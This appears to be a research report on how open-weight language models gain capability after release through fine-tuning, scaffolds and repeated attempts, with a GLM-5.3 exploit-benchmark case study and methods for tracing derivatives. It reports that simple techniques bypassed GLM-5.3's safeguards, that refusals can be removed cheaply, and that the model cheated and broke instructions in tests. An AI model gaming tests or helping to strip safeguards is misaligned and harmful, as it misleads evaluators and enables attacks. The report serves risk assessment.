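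| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 89.7 → 92.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 40.6 → 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 83.2 → 96.0 |

A model picked at random scored 11 to 18 points below the popular release. This gap probably exaggerates how much ability fine-tuning destroys. Some uploads are broken, and others descend from a pretrained base that was never good at answering questions in a set format. The test also cut replies off after 50 tokens in three subjects, which would lower the score of any model that reasons before answering. But the sample leans towards popular models, and the less popular majority may be worse. The average change for these families is clearly negative, but its size is uncertain.

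The popular release's rank implies that between 5% and 22% of the models in its family scored higher. Kahana and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best models and to score them, so selection noise inflates the gains. The overall gain of 0.8 points for Qwen 7B is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance, but the maths gains for Llama and Mistral are much too large for chance to explain.

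The paper's headline result, for Llama, is less of a community success than it sounds, because an appendix identifies the model as Nvidia's official maths fine-tune. It had few downloads, but a company with enormous resources made it. Mistral's gain of 40 points is the largest in the study, but the original 2023 model got only 41% of the maths questions right. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen started at 90% and gained 2.4 points. Alibaba had apparently already built into the newer Qwen much of what fine-tuners added to Mistral. A harder maths test might still reveal differences that this one was too easy to show.

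Download counts and model cards were poor guides to which models performed best. Of the 24 winners (the best model overall and in each of the five subjects, for each of four families), 22 had no published results for what they were good at. The only reliable way to find the winners was to run the models, and giving all 617 Llama models the full test requires about 1.5 million answers.

Kahana and colleagues cut this to about 31,000, or 50 per model on average. Their search gives every model the same 30 questions and keeps the best 100. It then asks the survivors more questions, again the same for all of them, drops the weaker half, and repeats until one is left. Thirty questions are too few to rank good models accurately, but they are enough to discard most uploads, which are more than 10% worse than the best one. Over 100 repetitions, the search's pick ranked between second and fourth in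 its family on average. Someone with a test for a hazardous subject could use the same method to look for the family's most capable model in that subject.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, recently got far more than this out of a much stronger base model. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says both models use the same pretrained base and that every gain came from post-training.

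Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, as part of the new training, Z.ai had the model practice cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve at finding vulnerabilities. According to KrASIA, the progress is in a fairly narrow set of abilities, and there is no sign that Z.ai has overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI overall.

Three organisations outside Z.ai have measured the model's ability to build exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. All three used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark then runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points depending on what it achieves, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

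| Tester | Measure | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 3.37 | 8.34 | 5.22 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Flaws, out of 41, where the exploit reached the top tier | 0 | 8 | 1 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, average points out of 16 | 3.4 | about 9.8 (best of three tries) | 9.2 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
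| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | – | 50 | 56 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | Full takeovers in 100 tasks on open-source software | 0 | 4 | 6 (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The Japanese comparison is the cleanest because the institute tested both GLM models with the same settings and one attempt per flaw. Capability drift was +31% of the available points. The institute's result for GLM-5.3 is also close to the 8.7 points that Z.ai reported.

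The AI safety institute at Japan's IPA nearly published the conclusion that GLM-5.3 was worse at writing attack code than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points in the first run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model. Submissions rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. The institute doesn't know which of the settings was responsible.

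CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger difference, but its GLM-5.3 figure takes the best of three tries, which raises any model's score. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found no refusals by GLM-5.2 on the ten ExploitBench tasks it checked, so that model's low scores reflect limited ability, and fewer refusals would not explain GLM-5.3's higher score.

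*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026) relays the detailed results in *Open weights, no brakes*. The two models are too close to separate on ExploitBench. On the second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and GLM-5.2 never did, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four is a small number, though, and if the two GLM models were equally good, the newer one would get all four successes by chance one time in sixteen. The eight top-tier exploits in the Japanese test are stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives one in 256.

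The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations or finished exploits for them in training. The test also runs V8 by itself, without the other protections of a real browser. Two further results suggest that the ability isn't confined to the benchmark. An Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

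Cheating is another reason for caution about individual scores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete multi-stage attacks, but also saw it cheat and break instructions in other tests. ExploitBench runs the submitted code, so a model can't pass by just describing an attack. Even so, the Japanese institute warns that a pass doesn't prove the exploit used the intended flaw.

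### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk writes that, according to Anthropic, someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison between their safeguards is a little uneven because a company that serves its own model can put filters around it, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without any. That difference affects risk, but it is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse. These figures also don't measure how safeguards changed from GLM-5.2, because CAISI used different requests and techniques. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so whether it would build exploits depended partly on how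 the task was presented.

### What a laboratory's result says about hobbyists

GLM-5.3 is a derivative by the definition used here, but a laboratory made it, not a hobbyist. Its scores show that training could get at least this much exploit-building ability from the base that GLM-5.2 used, although tests of GLM-5.2 in July gave little sign of it. Another laboratory with better training might get more from the same weights.

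The GLM scores don't show whether Z.ai drew out hidden ability or added new skill. Someone who favours the "wrapper" view could argue that the base model had already been trained on plenty of text about software flaws, and that practice only taught it to apply this knowledge. But one could also argue that applying it over hundreds of steps is itself a skill, and that GLM-5.2 lacked it. For someone deciding whether to release the weights, the answer matters less than the fact that testing the original release did not reveal what two months and further training could produce.

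The result is weak evidence of what ordinary fine-tuners can achieve. One obstacle is memory. If memory use grows in proportion to parameter count, the LoRA paper's figures for GPT-3 imply that a trillion-parameter model like Mistral's would need about 6.9 terabytes for full fine-tuning and 2 terabytes for an adapter. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars, has 141 gigabytes, so full fine-tuning would take at least 49 of them and an adapter at least 15. People can rent such machines, but few of those who upload models for fun will do so.

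Training through practice also costs more than training on examples. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 took nearly two hours per flaw, at an estimated cost of $16.57. If a training run needed 10,000 attempts of that length, generating them would cost about $166,000 at the same prices, not including the computation to update the weights. This is a rough estimate, because real training tasks may be shorter and a laboratory pays less than list price. Someone also has to build thousands of practice tasks with automatic grading that the model can't cheat.

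None of this protects anyone once a laboratory has published the weights, because people who want GLM-5.3's abilities can download the model instead of reproducing its training.

### When the base lacks the knowledge

Developers who expect people to modify a model can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of it by filtering its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing two or more terms that tend to appear in writing on hazardous biology. The stricter version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training and didn't lower scores on unrelated subjects.

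The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with two subsets of WMDP's biology questions. They pruned the benchmark first, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its multiple-choice questions right. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. A step is one update of the weights, based here on 16 passages of text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than every alternative in all comparisons except one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

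So an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering knowledge it already has, which takes at least ten times as much training. This is still cheap. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. The training text was a bigger obstacle than the computing, since the attack used a specialist collection of more than 24,000 documents that its owners share only with people who register. The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so a richer attacker could continue with more text.

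A filtered model can still answer questions about the knowledge it lacks if someone gives it a document containing the answers. Circuit breaking alone blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the documents. They point out that this may not help an attacker much, because a person who can find the right document could read it without the model.

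It isn't clear how far these results extend to a model like GLM-5.3. The filtered models were small and deliberately undertrained, and larger models may learn a new subject from less text. The questions test only factual knowledge, while building a weapon also takes practical skill. Filtering suits knowledge that appears in a limited set of documents, but hacking draws on ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove.

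### Data, computing power and expertise

The evidence suggests that a typical derivative scores slightly or clearly lower than its starting model on general tests, but higher in the subject its maker cared about. Some derivatives improve much more. The best public fine-tunes in the hidden-gems study beat a popular release by 1 to 14 points overall and by up to 40 in a single subject, with the largest gains on the weakest starting model. However, GLM-5.3 gained 31 points on a hard test after starting from one of the strongest open bases available.

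The resource that limits a modifier depends on the kind of gain. Drawing out ability a model already has depends mostly on the choice of data, since 1,000 good examples did almost as well as 59,000. Distillation depends on access to a stronger model that supplies the expertise, and its owner may notice and cut off that access. Adding missing knowledge requires specialist text. A skill like exploit-building needs a lot of all three resources, which for now favours companies.

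Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 costs about as much as a good laptop, while improving its hacking ability would probably cost far more. Most people who want a dangerous derivative will therefore take the strongest release they can find and remove only its refusals. So the capabilities of uncensored models are likely to jump most when developers publish new weights.

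## How much can scaffolds and tools add to the same weights?

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, which many papers call a harness, connects the model to other software. It sends the model a task and a list of commands, runs the commands the model writes, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times. The weights stay the same, so any gain comes from the information the model receives and the actions it can take.

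### What the software contributes

Tools can do work that a model does badly. A model that makes mistakes in long division can write a line of Python instead, and the scaffold will run it. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on 350 real software problems in two setups. In the first, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a strictly formatted list of edits, and 69% of its patches were too malformed to apply. When the model instead edited the files directly and the software produced the patch, the success rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2%.

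Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and putting relevant passages in the prompt. It can supply facts that training left out, as it did for the models trained on filtered biology data. It can also supply the answer itself. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), models could use the web while fixing known bugs in public software, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han threw out those runs and cut off the network. That was right for a test of programming skill, but an exploit the model finds is as useful to a criminal as one it writes.

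Long tasks also require managing memory and dividing up the work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested components for this by adding them one at a time to a minimal scaffold running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The test was ProgramBench, where a model has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. File-handling tools raised the model's score by 3.5 points. Compressing the conversation history cut the text sent to the model by 77% but lowered the score by 3.9 points, probably because the model lost details it needed later.

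Dividing the work among several agents helped only when the division suited the task. Three specialised agents, which studied the original program, compared outputs and reviewed the result, added 4.5 points to the score. A more general set of agents, organised around the usual stages of software development, lowered the score. All the scaffold's components together added 6.2 points. On one program, another model (Qwen3.7-Max) passed 25% of the tests with the minimal scaffold and 68% with the full one, while running the original program 43 times instead of 133.

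A scaffold can also let a model reason for longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that evaluators' usual token budgets may miss abilities that appear only with larger budgets, and that this problem may grow as models advance.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%. A scaffold can make many attempts and keep the first one that passes a check. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

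1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%, even though the model is no better at any single attempt.

The checker has to be reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Each attempt then has a 12% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and an 8.8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The first answer to pass is correct only 58% of the time, and the success rate over ten attempts is 52%, down from 72% with a perfect checker. Exploits are easy to check because the attack either takes over the test machine or doesn't. Testing whether instructions for making a pathogen work would require a laboratory, so repeated attempts help much less with those.

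Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes, mainly because some tasks are much harder for a model than others. GLM-5.3's 410 attempts work out at ten for each of the 41 flaws, and 50 succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the model would be expected to crack about 30 flaws. But it would also have 50 successes if it cracked five flaws every time and the other 36 never, in which case the nine extra attempts per flaw would add nothing. In an intermediate case, where half of all tasks had a 24% success rate per attempt and the other half were impossible, ten attempts per task would solve 47% of them.

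This effect can be strong. When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold on 45 hard programming tasks, the outcome typically changed on only 13% of them. If a model had an independent 50% chance of passing each task on every run, the outcome would change on half of them. At the 13% rate, a second attempt with a perfect checker would raise a model's score from 50% to about 56%, compared with 75% if the runs were independent.

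Extra attempts help most when they differ from one another. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for cybersecurity, found that the benefit was already shrinking by the fifth attempt. Some shrinkage would occur even if attempts were independent, because each one leaves fewer tasks unsolved. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hacking tasks, taking the best of several attempts added at most four points, and web browsing didn't seem to help. The model gave up on promising approaches too soon and misjudged its tools' time limits, and it could repeat these mistakes in each new attempt.

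### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because five points may be easy to get on one and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting them all into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with an enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

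CEG = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, but many of them, including Toolformer, involved fine-tuning. Among those that left the weights unchanged, putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, and asking the model to think step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a coding test, at about 80 times the usual running cost. One person could afford that for a single task, although it would be expensive for a company with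 millions of users.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because a calculator only helps with arithmetic. Newer models reason step by step unprompted, so asking them to adds much less.

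### The same model in different scaffolds

The table shows recent measurements of models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which all publish weights. Each row gives one model's lowest and highest scores, in percent, across the scaffolds in one comparison.

| Model | Test | Source | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Claw-SWE-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | 38.5 | 62.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | Claw-SWE-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | 62.9 | 73.1 |
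| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | 71.5 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | Liu and Han | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Verified, 445 tasks | Liu and Han | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Pro | Hu and colleagues | 33.7 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgramBench | Hu and colleagues | 45.1 | 52.8 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 10 points from a change of scaffold in a study by Zheng and colleagues, but less than two in one by Liu and Han. Much of the difference comes from which scaffolds each study compared. Zheng and colleagues tested seven, and one of them, GenericAgent, came last with all three models, though it was also the cheapest. Without GenericAgent and a modified version of it, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrinks to 4.4 points for GLM-5.1 and 5.6 for DeepSeek, but it is still 10.3 for Qwen.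 Liu and Han compared three established coding scaffolds. On average, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points.

For routine bug-fixing, replacing a poor scaffold with a decent one can raise scores a lot, but moving from a decent one to the best adds only a few points. Stronger models also seem to gain less from scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

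ProgramBench doesn't fit this pattern, because only the newest models in Hu and colleagues' study consistently benefited from the complex scaffold there. Weak models may be unable to use elaborate tools on large, open-ended jobs. The right scaffold also depends on the model. OpenCode, the third scaffold in Liu and Han's study, did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it cut off long replies and didn't let the model continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks.

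Some scaffolds mainly make a model more consistent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested the open-weight Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in three scaffolds. Its average score was about 0.05 higher in two of them than in the third, but its best score out of three attempts was nearly the same. Someone who can try three times and keep the best result therefore gains less from a better scaffold.

Scaffolds may have more room to improve results in security work. In June 2026, the security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common website flaw, where changing an ID number in a request reveals another user's data. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gives the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of reports that are correct with the share of flaws found. GPT-5.5 scored 20% in an ordinary scaffold and 61% in Semgrep's own, which lists every place the application accepts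 requests and directs the model to each one. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 28% to 53%. Semgrep ran each setup once and has an interest in its product doing well, but the differences are large.

Both of those models are closed. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39% with little more than a prompt, and Semgrep did not report testing it in the better scaffold. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% on the same benchmark in August, so gaps of about 12 points could be noise. In that run, 83% of GLM-5.2's reports were correct, but it found only 16% of the flaws, so a list of places to look might help it a lot.

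### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

The largest gaps appear in tasks where a model has to learn as it goes. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals. The score depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

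The standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at a low reasoning setting, the version released in September scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the adapted one. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. More reasoning partly made up for the lost memory, but a gap of 35.9 percentage points remained.

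OpenAI had found the cause in July while investigating an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

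OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard scaffold arguably hides ability the model already has. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, wants to use the same interface for every developer's model. That makes sense for ranking models, but the adapted score is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a custom scaffold for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with no internet access and a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts and saved confirmed rules in files. But Frieder also compressed the model and used further-trained weights in one entry, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the scaffold.

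### Old weights and unchanged files

A model can gain ability after its release without any change to its weights. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a scaffold in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official software. When a game scored below 80, the system replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which helped raise the score.

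Evidence over longer periods is mixed. Hu and colleagues ran two DeepSeek models from early 2025, V3 and R1, in a 2026 version of OpenCode and in a minimal scaffold. On bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode helped V3 considerably but did little for R1. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain for a fixed model but nearly doubled the tokens used. Scaffolds don't improve steadily, but one good idea could raise the scores of weights that are years old.

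Newer scaffolds can also add abilities to derivatives. Someone could run an uncensored model from 2025 in a coding scaffold from 2027. The model would still comply with requests, and it could do things that nobody had seen it do when it was uploaded. This won't always work well. Liu and Han cite another study in which models fine-tuned for one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different one. People who want the most capable system will usually switch to newer weights, so better scaffolds for old models matter most to people who have limited hardware or already have a model with its refusals removed.

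A monitor that examines only model files can't detect what scaffolds and tools add, because the files stay the same. Some scaffolds are public, such as the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, but a private one leaves no trace on a model hub. Travis Lanham, Armadin's technology chief, says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that an attacker can run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

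## Can a modified model be traced to its parent?

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name a model's parent, and many don't. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, analysed over 800,000 models on the site. About 36% had no model card, and about a third of the cards that did exist contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Many of the rest named only the family's original release. After reading 500 cards by hand, they estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, or at most about one model in five overall. The site has more than tripled in size since then, so the share may have changed.

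Declarations can also be wrong. Someone who wants to avoid a licence can rename a model and claim to have trained it from scratch. Careful developers make mistakes too. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence that one of the Pythia models, which researchers use to study training, was trained on a different version of its dataset than its documentation states.

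Exact copies are easy to find by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A file's checksum stays the same when someone renames the file or uploads it to another account. But changing a single weight produces a completely different checksum, so finding modified models requires a measure of similarity.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes each one slightly. Two models trained from scratch start from random numbers, so their weights are unrelated even if they learn the same skills. The invented example below shows a layer with four units, the simple computing elements that make up a neural network. Each unit has two incoming weights.

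| Unit | Parent | Light fine-tune | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.88, 0.13) | (−0.4, 0.7) |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.8) | (−0.19, 0.78) | (0.2, −0.9) |
| 3 | (−0.7, −0.3) | (−0.72, −0.29) | (0.8, 0.3) |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.6) | (0.33, −0.61) | (−0.6, −0.2) |

To get the distance between two models, subtract their weights, square the eight differences, add them up and take the square root:

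- parent to fine-tune: √0.0033 ≈ 0.06
- parent to independent model: √8.68 ≈ 2.9

The independent model is about 50 times further away. With real models, a cutoff is harder to choose because distances also depend on model size and length of training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking at the order of the units. Its test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once. In the example, the parent's units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with the fine-tune's units 1, 2, 3 and 4, but with the independent model's units 3, 1, 4 and 2. The independent model has learned fairly similar units, but their positions depend on its own random start.

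The test statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from the same position. The fine-tune has r = 1. For the independent model, Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0.

With four units, unrelated models would line up perfectly once in 24 tries. With ten, it would happen once in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the evidence from every layer, so its p-values can be extremely small. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a match at least this good between unrelated models.)

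Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. For Llama 2 and its fine-tunes, the p-values were about as small as the software could represent. These fine-tunes included Llemma, a maths model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Llama 2 70B to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral. It did not falsely link two models that the team trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

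This version of the test requires both models' weights but doesn't require running either model. Its main limitation is that it shows only that two models are related, not how. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 give the same kind of result as Llama 2 and one of its fine-tunes.

### Rebuilding a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues try to work out which models descend from which. Their method first groups models into families by the distance between their weights. Within a family, the closest models are probably parent and child. In one tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models. For models made with adapters, the method instead uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights. A model made with a rank-16 adapter differs from its parent by a matrix of rank 16 at most, while two such siblings can differ by a matrix of rank up to 32.

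Distance is the same in both directions, so the method needs another clue to tell parent from child. It uses kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of weights contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight and E denotes an average. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad pretraining and falls during narrow fine-tuning. Of two closely related fine-tunes, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent. An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links whose direction conflicts with this kurtosis pattern.

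The tests used collections of 105 image models from five families, and a link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 100% for adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tunes. It was about 90% within each family when the collection mixed adapters and full fine-tunes, and 79% for a deeper tree of 121 models. Compression reduced accuracy only slightly, by four points when 90% of the weights were deleted and by less than one point when half the models were quantized.

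Each reconstruction took seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor. But the researchers gave the method the number of families and whether each model came from broad or narrow training. An investigator on a public hub would have to guess the number of families and might get the type of training wrong. The only test on models from the hub used five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the method got one link wrong. None of these tests used language models, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

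### Tests that need only outputs

An investigator can send prompts to a modified model offered through a website even if the company doesn't share its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives a suspect model random prompts with no obvious continuation and records the first token of each reply. The test counts how often these tokens match the candidate parent's and compares that count with the matches for unrelated "control" models.

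Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 45%. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 3000) ≈ 0.013

so the gap of five points is 3.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 19,000 tries. With only 300 prompts, the same gap would be 1.2 standard errors and prove nothing. The candidate has to beat every control by a significant margin.

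In two collections totaling over 600 models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, the test found 80% to 90% of the true links, and 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct. Choosing more informative prompts cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500. With more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also named more wrong parents, because it picked up weak similarities between models with similar training data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, 55% of the named parents were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, the test can mistake one medical model for a derivative of another.

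*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes instead. Historians use a similar method to identify which manuscript a scribe copied, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same error independently. The method finds multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. It then tests the suspected derivative on those questions, with the options in different orders. In one example with 40 selected questions, a post-trained Qwen model gave the same answer as its pretrained base on 39, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

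Across 770 pairs of public models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. This accuracy is good for testing one suspected derivative, but less so for screening many models. If ten of 1,000 models were real derivatives, the test would flag about nine of them, along with about ten unrelated models.

Kuditipudi and colleagues offer much stronger guarantees to developers who kept a record of their training. Models retain recent training text slightly better than older text, and a derivative inherits this pattern. Their test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to passages from the original's training data, then checks whether it is higher for passages that came later in training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not show the pattern, even if it was trained on the same text.

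The correlation is small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it can be detected across many passages. On over 40 fine-tunes of the Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. Outsiders can't run it on most open-weight models because the developers don't publish their training data or its order. A developer could run the test privately or disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

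Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from text alone, without querying it. One method needed over a million tokens to reach a typical p-value of 0.025. Another worked with 640 tokens, but it takes more computation because it requires retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data, and its results varied a lot. Neither is practical for tracing a single social media post.

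### Watermarks

A developer can also mark a model before releasing it. One common watermark uses a secret key to label part of the vocabulary "green" at each step and makes the model favour green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. A text with 80 would be 30/√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.9 standard deviations above that, and a count at least that high should occur in about one in two million unmarked texts.

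Closed models add this watermark while choosing each token, but someone running an open-weight model can switch that step off. The developer therefore has to train the model itself to favour green tokens. GaussMark instead adds secret random noise to some of the weights. Its detector checks whether moving the weights further in the direction of the noise would make a text more probable.

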